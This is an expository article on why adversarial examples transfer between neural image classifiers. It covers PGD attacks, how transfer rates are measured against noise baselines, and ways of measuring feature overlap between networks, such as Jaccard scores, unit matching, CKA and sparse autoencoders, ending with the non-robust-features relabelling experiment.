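# Do shared internal features explain why adversarial examples transfer between neural classifiers?

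## Adversarial transfer and what it would mean to explain it

Adversarial transfer is the tendency of an input that fools one machine-learning model to fool another. For example, an attacker alters a photograph of a truck so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier labels it a car. A different classifier often mislabels the same altered picture, even though another team may have built it with a different design and trained it on other photographs. The model the attacker uses to make the alteration is the source model, and the one they then try it on is the target model.

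Transfer matters for security because an attacker can develop an attack on their own model and use it against a system they cannot inspect. It is also puzzling, since separately trained networks have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. One proposed explanation is that the networks contain the same internal features.

A classifier takes an input, here the pixel values of an image, gives each of a fixed set of classes a score, and outputs the class with the highest score. A neural classifier computes these scores in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A unit is one measurable component of a network, such as a neuron, a channel or an element of a learned dictionary. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mixture of units.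 An attribution is a score for how much a unit contributes to a given output, for example the unit's activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

Individual units need not correspond to individual features. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units and those that most strongly activated random mixtures of units. Judging by eye, they found both kinds of collection equally coherent. This was early evidence that counting the units two networks share may not measure how many features they share.

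### Making an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although its true class stays the same. Most work on images limits the change to each colour value of each pixel to a maximum, written ε. Ordinary images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 lets each one move up or down by at most 16.

The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented as the many-step form of an older one-step attack. Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss:

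$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its true class and $L$ the loss.

1. Start from the original image $x$, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, the direction in pixel space along which the loss rises fastest.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value up or down by the same small step α.
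4. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. A further clip keeps the result a valid image.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings, with a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255, a step size of α = 1.6/255 and ten steps. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step therefore just reaches the limit.

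An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, so PGD lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true one. (The "target" in "targeted" is the chosen class, not the target model.) Targeted transfer is much harder to achieve. It is also more informative, because a badly disturbed image can be misclassified in many ways and only one of those errors counts as success.

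### The transfer rate and its baseline

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples fooling the source model that also fool the target model. Suppose both models classify 1,000 images correctly, and an attack then alters all of them. If 900 of the altered images fool the source, and 270 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 270/900, or 30%.

That 30% alone does not show that the attack exploits anything the two models share, because the target might misclassify as many images after any disturbance of that strength. Interpreting the rate requires a baseline, the share of the same images that the target misclassifies when random noise of the same size is added instead. If the target misclassifies 18 of the 900 images (2%) with noise, 28 of the 30 percentage points remain to be explained, but if it misclassifies 225 (25%), only five do.

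*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a model that adds up weighted inputs to explain why random noise usually has little effect. A perturbation η changes the sum by $w \cdot \eta$, where $w$ is the list of weights. If each entry of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight, every contribution is positive and the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of equal size. On a 784-pixel image, the chosen perturbation then moves the sum 28 times as far as noise typically does.

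A measure of transfer must also exclude images that the target misclassifies when they are unaltered. One of the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested was a linear model with a heavy penalty on large weights. It misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial examples made on a small neural network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so the result shows no transfer.

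### History: the discovery of transfer, 2013 to 2016

Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer while searching for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the other. The smallest perturbations that worked on the first network caused an error rate of 26.2% in the second and 5.9% in the third, compared with about 2.5% for noise. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, those rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the larger size still caused under 3%. Sharing training data seems to have mattered more than sharing layer sizes, though three small networks are weak evidence. The paper did not explain why the errors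 transferred.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation. They argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions of input space rather than rare pockets, because any large enough perturbation roughly along the input gradient will work. In their view, networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data, so their gradients point in similar directions. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear one and one whose units respond only near stored points. The deep network and the linear model chose the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both erred, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the other shallow model. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer but did not account for all of it.

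By 2016 transfer had become a practical attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) sent inputs to a remote classifier run by the company MetaMind, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and made adversarial examples on the substitute. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. In a follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed only 800 queries to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. This training makes the substitute copy the target's labels but does not require it to copy the target's internals.

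The follow-up also tested transfer between different kinds of model. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples made for a logistic regression. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on input values and has no neurons or layers, so it cannot share matching units with a logistic regression. The neural network was the most robust target. Across all the kinds of source model, including neural networks, it misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples.

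### Measuring transfer now

The common set-up today uses 1,000 images from a set compatible with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and one source model, usually the convolutional network ResNet-50. Wang, Ge and colleagues used it to compare more than a hundred attacks on a fixed panel of target models. Their success rate is the share of all adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, including those that did not fool the source, so it is not quite the transfer rate defined above. The two are close when the attack nearly always fools the source.

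In these results, transfer depends heavily on the attack. Plain iterated gradient steps (PGD without the random start) fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. An attack called OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, fooled the same transformer 90.6% of the time. The two networks and whatever they share were the same under both attacks, so a transfer rate describes a pair of models together with an attack. Relating transfer rates to overlap between models therefore requires holding the attack fixed.

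The choice of source model matters as much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with a limit of 16/255 against ordinary classifiers. Its average success rate was 6.2% when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50 and 78.5% when it was a transformer hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Benchmarks that use only unhardened source models can therefore understate what an attacker could do. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, for defended targets, the expected loss of accuracy when the attacker may also choose a defended source is 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet.

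Other choices raise transfer rates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a perturbation limit of 16/255 is so large that an attack may succeed by degrading the image, without finding any weakness the models share. When they lowered the limit to 4/255, the best average rate from ResNet-50 fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. A smaller perturbation would also weaken genuine transfer, so this drop alone doesn't show that image damage explains the higher rate. Their targeted test is stronger evidence. At 16/255, with images just as disturbed, the best attack produced the chosen class in only 11.7% of cases, and most attacks stayed near zero.

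Reported transfer rates also depend on how they are calculated. Wang, Zheng and colleagues keep only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. The 2026 benchmark's formula counts every wrong answer on an adversarial example, including any mistakes the model would have made without an attack. Across all its gradient-based attacks, weak and strong, the error rate of an adversarially trained target stays between 39.7% and 49.7%, while the vision transformer's ranges from 7.5% to 68.4%. Most of the adversarially trained model's 39.7% minimum is probably such mistakes. The benchmark's averages also include the source model's own score. Excluding it lowers the average for plain iterated steps from 27.7% to 21.7%.

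Even figures that look comparable may not be. Both 2026 papers report success rates for the MEF attack from a ResNet-50 source to a vision transformer at 16/255, but one gives 68.4% and the other 33.8%. The papers selected their images differently and may not have used the same trained weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues themselves identify differences in weights as a problem, because recent releases of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones.

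### Four things "explain" can mean

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two networks by counting the important units they share. They often express it as a Jaccard similarity, which is the size of the two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. The statement that shared features explain transfer can then mean any of four things.

1. Overlap predicts transfer: pairs of networks with more overlap have higher transfer rates. A correlation across many pairs is enough to support this, even if something else, such as similar training data, produces both.
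2. Transfer requires overlap. A single pair with hardly any overlap and a transfer rate well above the noise baseline would refute it.
3. Overlap is enough for transfer. Here the counterexample is a pair with high overlap whose adversarial examples do not carry over.
4. Changing overlap changes transfer. Testing this takes an experiment that alters what two networks share, holds accuracy and the attack steady, and finds that the rate moves.

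Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others open. For example, feature overlap might increase transfer whenever it is present, even if much transfer happens without it. Counterexamples are also only as reliable as the measure of overlap. A method that fails to match corresponding units will make two similar networks look dissimilar, so transfer between them will seem not to require shared features.

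There are three competing explanations of what the networks have in common. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features from the data, meaning patterns that do predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that the networks arrange their features similarly. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must represent some of them in directions that are not orthogonal, and on their account an attack transfers when the angles between features are similar in both networks. The third explanation is that similar input-output behaviour is enough, because two networks that compute the same function are fooled by the same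 altered inputs, however different they are internally. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this for an idealised case in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*.

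## How overlap between two networks is measured

Testing the shared-features explanation requires measuring the overlap between two networks. The Jaccard similarity uses only the units that matter most in each network. Other measures compare the networks' activations as a whole, and they can give a high score to a pair whose Jaccard similarity is no higher than chance.

### The Jaccard procedure

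Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two image classifiers use the same units to recognise trucks, and picks a layer with 512 units in both.

1. Run a set of truck photographs through each network and compute every unit's attribution to the truck score. If the attribution is activation times gradient, it estimates how far the score would fall if the activation dropped to zero. Average the results over the photographs.
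2. In each network, keep the $k$ units with the highest averages. Call the two sets $A$ and $B$.
3. Decide which unit of the second network corresponds to which unit of the first (unit matching).
4. Compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets.

If $m$ units are in both sets, the score is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{m}{2k - m}$$

With $k = 50$ and 25 shared units, the union has 75 members and the score is 25/75, or about 0.33. The score is below one half, even though the networks share half of each set, because the union includes the 25 unshared units from each network.

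Two random sets would also overlap a little. Each of the 50 units in $A$ has a 50 in 512 chance of being in $B$, so the expected intersection is 50²/512, or about 4.9 units, and the expected score is about 0.05. The size of a random intersection typically varies by about two units either way, so 25 shared units is far more than chance would produce.

### Choices that change the score

The chance level rises with $k$. For random sets of $k$ units out of $n$, it is roughly $k/(2n-k)$. In a layer of 512 units, this is 0.05 for $k = 50$ and 0.33 for $k = 256$. A score of 0.33 is therefore strong evidence of overlap when $k = 50$ but no evidence when $k = 256$. Dividing the score by its chance level gives 6.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

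Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, report overlap in this form. Within single language models, they looked for units that respond selectively to descriptions of one of five personality traits, then compared the top 10% of units for each pair of traits. Every ratio was far below 1, so the sets overlapped less than random sets would. A raw Jaccard score would have hidden this, because a score below about 0.05 looks like slight overlap but may be less than chance would produce. Part of the result probably comes from the selection rule, which ranked a unit high for a trait only if it was more active for that trait than for the other four. This makes it hard for one unit to enter two sets.

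There is no natural value of $k$ either. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open language models need on each token (a word or part of a word) to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If image classifiers behave similarly, then for two networks of different sizes, neither the same $k$ nor the same percentage captures an equal part of what each one uses. Plotting the ratio to chance over a range of $k$ is safer than reporting one value.

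The attribution method changes which units enter the sets. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance, which measures how much of the input's total attribution flows through a hidden unit. It adds up the unit's contribution as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real image, whereas activation times gradient uses only the real image. The two can differ a lot when the output has levelled off and the gradient is close to zero. Ranking neurons by weight is cruder and does worse. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) found only slightly more than 25% overlap between the top tenth of neurons by weight and the neurons that matter for accuracy in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Even proper attribution methods can disagree. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of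 Language Models* (2024) compared pairs of them on language models and found that one method's list contained most of the neurons on the other's, but also many that the other had missed. A low Jaccard score between two networks therefore means little if the researcher scored them with different methods.

The choice of images also matters, because some units respond to edges or brightness and contribute to almost every class. These units can fill the top of both lists, and the overlap then has little to do with trucks. The random baseline of 0.05 doesn't correct for this, but a comparison between classes does. If the first network's truck units overlap with the second network's aeroplane units as much as with its truck units, the score reflects general-purpose units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison inside language models. It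 takes the top 0.1% of neurons for each of many tasks, computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair of tasks, and tests whether tasks from the same domain overlap more than tasks from different domains. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, it randomly reassigns the domain labels 10,000 times and recomputes the difference each time.

Another useful baseline is the overlap between two untrained networks of the same design. These networks have learned nothing, so any overlap between them comes from the design or the method. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution methods and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

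### The matching problem

The example so far assumes that someone knows which units correspond, but unit numbers are arbitrary. If a researcher copies a trained network, shuffles the 512 units of one layer in the copy, and rearranges the next layer's incoming weights to match, the copy produces the same outputs as the original. Every adversarial example that fools the original therefore also fools the copy. But if the researcher compares units by number, the Jaccard similarity of the two networks drops to about 0.05.

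The oldest remedy is to match units by their activations. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an early convolutional network on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. The copies had almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They ran the ImageNet validation images through two of the copies and computed, for each pair of units on the same layer, the correlation

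$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(X_i - \mu_i)(Y_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

where $X_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in one network, $Y_j$ that of unit $j$ in the other, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit whose activations are all twice as large still matches perfectly.

Li and colleagues used these correlations to match units in two ways. Many-to-one matching pairs each unit in the first network with its most correlated unit in the second, even if several units share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every unit a different partner and maximizes the total correlation. The two methods mostly agreed on units with a close counterpart, but the other units were often much less correlated with their one-to-one partners. Li and colleagues suggest this happens when, for example, one network uses six units to cover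 the variation among human faces and the other uses five, which leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

Many units had no good counterpart at all, and the share varied greatly between layers.

| Layer | Units | No counterpart with correlation above 0.5 | Units with a counterpart (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
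| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

These figures limit how high a Jaccard score can be. Suppose a researcher keeps the top 50 units in conv4 and accepts only matches above 0.5. If important units are no easier to match than others, about 4 of the 50 have a counterpart anywhere in the other network, so the score cannot exceed 4/96, or 0.04. That is less than the 0.07 expected from random sets in a layer where all 384 units are matched. The chance level therefore has to be calculated under the same matching rule. With only 31 matched pairs, two random sets of 50 would share about half a unit on average, so a score of 0.04 would be well above chance.

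A feature may be present in a network even if no single unit there matches it, because several units may represent it together. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In conv1, predictions from an average of 4.7 units had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.17 without the penalty. In conv2, predictions from an average of 2.5 units had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. They concluded that small groups of units in both networks span the same subspaces (the same sets of possible mixtures), while the individual units within each group differ. This agrees with the early finding of Szegedy and colleagues that mixtures of units look as meaningful as single ones. However, the evidence comes from the first two layers. In conv3 to conv5, where single units matched worst, predictions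 were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

A newer remedy is to train one dictionary on several networks. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a network's activations into a list of mostly zero values over a large dictionary, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the few active elements. Normally each network gets its own autoencoder, so researchers must match dictionary elements across networks instead of neurons. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this for vision models. During training, an encoder turns one model's activations into values over a shared dictionary, and every model has its own decoder, which must rebuild that model's activations from those values. Each dictionary element then has the same index in every network, so a researcher can compute attributions for the elements and compare the top-$k$ lists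 directly. The learned elements ranged from colours and textures to objects and their parts.

However, giving networks a shared dictionary doesn't guarantee that they all use the same elements. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a shared dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters each. It kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate autoencoders achieve, and its elements' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate dictionaries matched afterwards. They also trained two earlier shared-dictionary methods, universal sparse autoencoders and SPARC, on the same models. For many of the elements these methods produced, nearly all of the activation in at least one pair of models came from a single model. SPARC gave higher correlations than SharedSAE when active elements were selected jointly across all four models,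 but joint selection makes elements active together by construction. When elements were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE gave higher correlations. Researchers should therefore encode each network separately to measure overlap between two classifiers fairly.

A shared dictionary is trained to find what networks have in common, so it probably overstates their overlap. Separate dictionaries tend to understate it, because a failed match looks like a real difference between the networks. Agreement between the two approaches would be more convincing than a high score from either alone.

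Matching by concept label is the easiest method to apply. A person or a language model describes what activates each unit, and units with the same description count as a match. This method works between networks of any design, but units with the same label may respond to different inputs or affect the output differently.

Two networks can also be compared without matching their units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* computes Jaccard scores between the neurons used for different tasks within each of six language models, then measures how similar the rankings of task pairs are between models. For image classifiers, the same method could test whether truck units overlap more with car units than with bird units in both networks. A high correlation between the two sets of scores would show that the networks divide their units among classes in a similar pattern,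 but their features could still be quite different.

### One-sided overlap

The Jaccard similarity is symmetric, but transfer runs from a source model to a target model. An attacker who exploits ten features of the source needs those ten to matter in the target, however many other features the target has. The one-sided measure $|A \cap B|/|A|$ accounts for this, where $A$ is the source's set of important features and $B$ is the target's. If the source has 10 important features, the target has 60, and they share 9, the one-sided score is 0.9 from source to target and 0.15 in the other direction, and the Jaccard similarity is also 0.15.

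Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used this measure to compare what they call salient concepts. A concept in their sense is a set of input parts, such as regions of an image, that affect the output in combination. For a set $S$ of regions, its effect on the network's output $v$ is

$$I(S \mid x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

where $x_T$ is the image with every region outside $T$ masked. For a wheel and a windscreen, this is the output with both visible, minus the output with only the wheel, minus the output with only the windscreen, plus the output with neither. It is zero if the two regions contribute independently. A concept is salient if the size of its effect is more than 5% of the largest effect for that image. Li and Zhang found only about 20 to 80 salient concepts per input. Because the concepts consist of input regions,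 both networks use the same names for them and there is nothing to match.

The researchers applied this measure to pairs of networks trained on the same task, some with the same design and some with different ones. When they raised the first network's threshold from 5% to 30% of its largest effect and left the second network's at 5%, the share of the first network's concepts that were also salient in the second rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. For random sets of the same sizes, the share was usually below 0.05. The overlap was therefore greatest for the concepts with the largest effects. However, this random baseline is easy to beat because it draws from all possible combinations of regions, most of which hardly affect either network. A harder test would draw from combinations of similar size that substantially affect at least one network. The image tasks were also simple, such as telling a handwritten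 three from other digits.

A more basic limitation is that the formula uses only network outputs on masked images, so two networks that compute the same function get a score of 1 even if they compute it differently. This kind of concept overlap therefore measures similarity of behaviour and cannot show that two networks contain corresponding internal parts.

### Comparing whole representations

Another family of measures takes the activations of an entire layer and asks whether two networks arrange the same images in the same way. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Put one network's activations in a table $X$, with a row for each of $N$ images and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's mean. Do the same for the other network to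 get $Y$. In its simplest, linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If each network had a single unit, CKA would be the squared correlation of the two units' activations. More generally, one can compute the similarity of every pair of images inside each network, and CKA then measures how well the two lists of similarities agree. It runs from 0 to 1, and the layers can have different numbers of units.

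CKA needs no unit matching. The shuffled copy from earlier scores exactly 1 without it, and so does a rotated copy, in which every unit is a new mixture of the old ones and the next layer's weights undo the mixing. The rotated copy has the same outputs as the original, but its units may have no individual counterparts, so a Jaccard score would usually be low even after the best matching. This makes CKA suitable for cases like the one Li and colleagues describe, where networks share subspaces but not units. For the same reason, CKA cannot identify which features two networks share. The directions along which activations vary most dominate the score, so it might hardly drop if one network lacked a faint pattern that an attack exploits.

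Large networks can also score high when their features are unrelated. If the activations were independent random numbers and both layers had $p$ units, the expected CKA on $N$ images would be roughly $p/(p+N)$. Two unrelated layers of 4,096 units, compared on 1,000 images, would score about 0.8. Real activations are less varied than random numbers, which changes the figure, but the score is still too high.

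Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that this kind of inflation affects existing similarity measures in general, and that scores rise as networks get deeper or wider. The hypothesis is that capable models converge on the same representation of the world. They corrected each measure by comparing its score with the scores that random permutation produces. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared for measures of global arrangement, but similarity between local neighbourhoods remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that CKA was among the measures whose upward trend with model size largely disappeared, while several measures based on shared nearest neighbours kept theirs.

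A nearest-neighbour measure works as follows. For each image, list the $k$ images with the most similar activations in one network, do the same in the other, and find what fraction of the two lists agree. Averaged over $N$ images, the score is

$$\chi_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{X}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{Y}(i)|}{k}$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k^{X}(i)$ is the list for image $i$ in the first network. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) introduced this form to compare layers of one network, and it works equally well between two. Its chance level is simple, about $k/N$, or 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000 images.

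Gröger and colleagues found that networks agree on which images are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. This matters for transfer because whether a small perturbation pushes an image over a class boundary depends on distances and directions. Two networks could agree on every list of neighbours while the same perturbation moves the image in different directions inside them. Scores computed on unaltered images, by any of these methods, don't show whether this happens.

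### Whether neurons are the right units

Counting shared neurons makes most sense if each neuron represents one feature. Many researchers came to doubt this because some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and sparse autoencoders became a popular way to separate those features.

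*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the original evidence that networks store features across unrelated neurons had been misread. Part of that evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to be stored in a set of dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata, who helped find this circuit in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after Cammarata changed the architecture and retrained the network at the same size on the same data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are treated separately. The essay is informal, and Cammarata notes that this percentage depends on how weak an activation is counted and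 on what qualifies as a single job. The image result is more relevant here because it suggests that how much neurons mix concepts depends on the architecture. Neuron overlap may therefore be a reasonable measure for some classifiers and a poor one for others.

Recent work on language models also supports using neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons in the model they studied have one role or one that clearly dominates. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed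 two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although it seems to have unrelated roles if one looks only at what activates it.

Correlating activations compares neurons by the inputs that activate them, but two neurons in different networks could have the same effect on the output while sharing only some of those inputs. A neuron with a clear function in one network also need not have a counterpart in another. The studies by Arora, Tigges and Shone mainly address whether neurons can be interpreted within a network, which is a separate question from whether they correspond between networks.

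Dictionary elements can also be hard to match, even when the dictionaries come from the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They matched elements one-to-one and counted an element as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of elements were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared elements were also interpretable, so they were not simply noise. An older type of autoencoder, trained with a different sparsity penalty, learned more similar elements from run to run.

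If 42% of the elements in two equal-sized dictionaries match, their Jaccard similarity is 0.42/1.58, or 0.27. If 30% match, it is 0.18. Both scores come from comparing a network with itself, so a researcher who trains one dictionary on each of two image classifiers and finds an overlap of 0.2 can't tell whether the mismatch comes from the networks or from variation in dictionary training. The researcher needs to train at least two dictionaries on each network and use the agreement within a network as the upper reference point, with the random sets as the lower one.

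Training longer raises this ceiling, but a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately before its elements stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched elements rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, even though the dictionary trained on the least data already reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference.

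Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable elements carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur from run to run. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about neurons in early image-classifier layers. If this conclusion also holds for the later layers of modern classifiers, two networks could have few matching units or dictionary elements and still represent nearly the same features.

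## The view that networks learn the same fragile features from the data

Comparing units may miss what two networks share if the networks can represent nearly the same features with few matching units. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this problem by defining features in terms of the data. They argue that because training rewards accuracy, separately trained networks come to rely on the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features causes all of them to misclassify the input.

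### Robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover a task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or respond to a texture that no person would notice. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the class on average:

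$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees with the class after the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. Suppose furriness and a faint texture both have an average agreement of 0.8. If the worst perturbation lowers furriness's agreement by 0.2, to 0.6, furriness is robust. If the worst perturbation lowers the texture's agreement by 1.5, to −0.7, the texture is non-robust because it now points to the wrong class.

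For a linear feature, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the loss of agreement equals the $\varepsilon m n$ that Goodfellow and colleagues derived, so it grows with the number of pixels. A pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels can therefore predict the class very well and still be non-robust.

Standard training treats robust and non-robust features alike, because any feature that helps predict the class lowers the loss. Adversarial training computes the loss after the worst perturbation, so relying on non-robust features raises the loss.

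Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that this definition is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature with the same values on all the data, for example by adding a term that is zero on natural images but changes sharply under perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions do not fully capture the intuitive idea, and the case for their view rests on an experiment.

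### The relabelling experiment

The experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 it goes as follows.

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original training images.
2. Pick a new class for each training image, for example "frog" for a photograph of a dog.
3. Run a targeted attack until the network classifies the image as the new class. The perturbation can have a length of at most 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that would move each one by about 2.3/255.
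4. Label the altered image with the new class. It still looks like a dog, but its label is now "frog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered, relabelled images only.
6. Test this network on unaltered images with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they used the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". They also used a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, with a larger perturbation limit.

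| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either set. Nearly all the altered images look mislabelled to a person, so the new network can hardly have learned from anything a person would recognise. The next-class version is the stricter test, because a network that relied on the visible dog would learn to call dogs frogs and would fail on clean photographs. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real frogs. This also answers the worry about artificial features, because the new network would have failed on clean images if the perturbations had changed only a meaningless added term.

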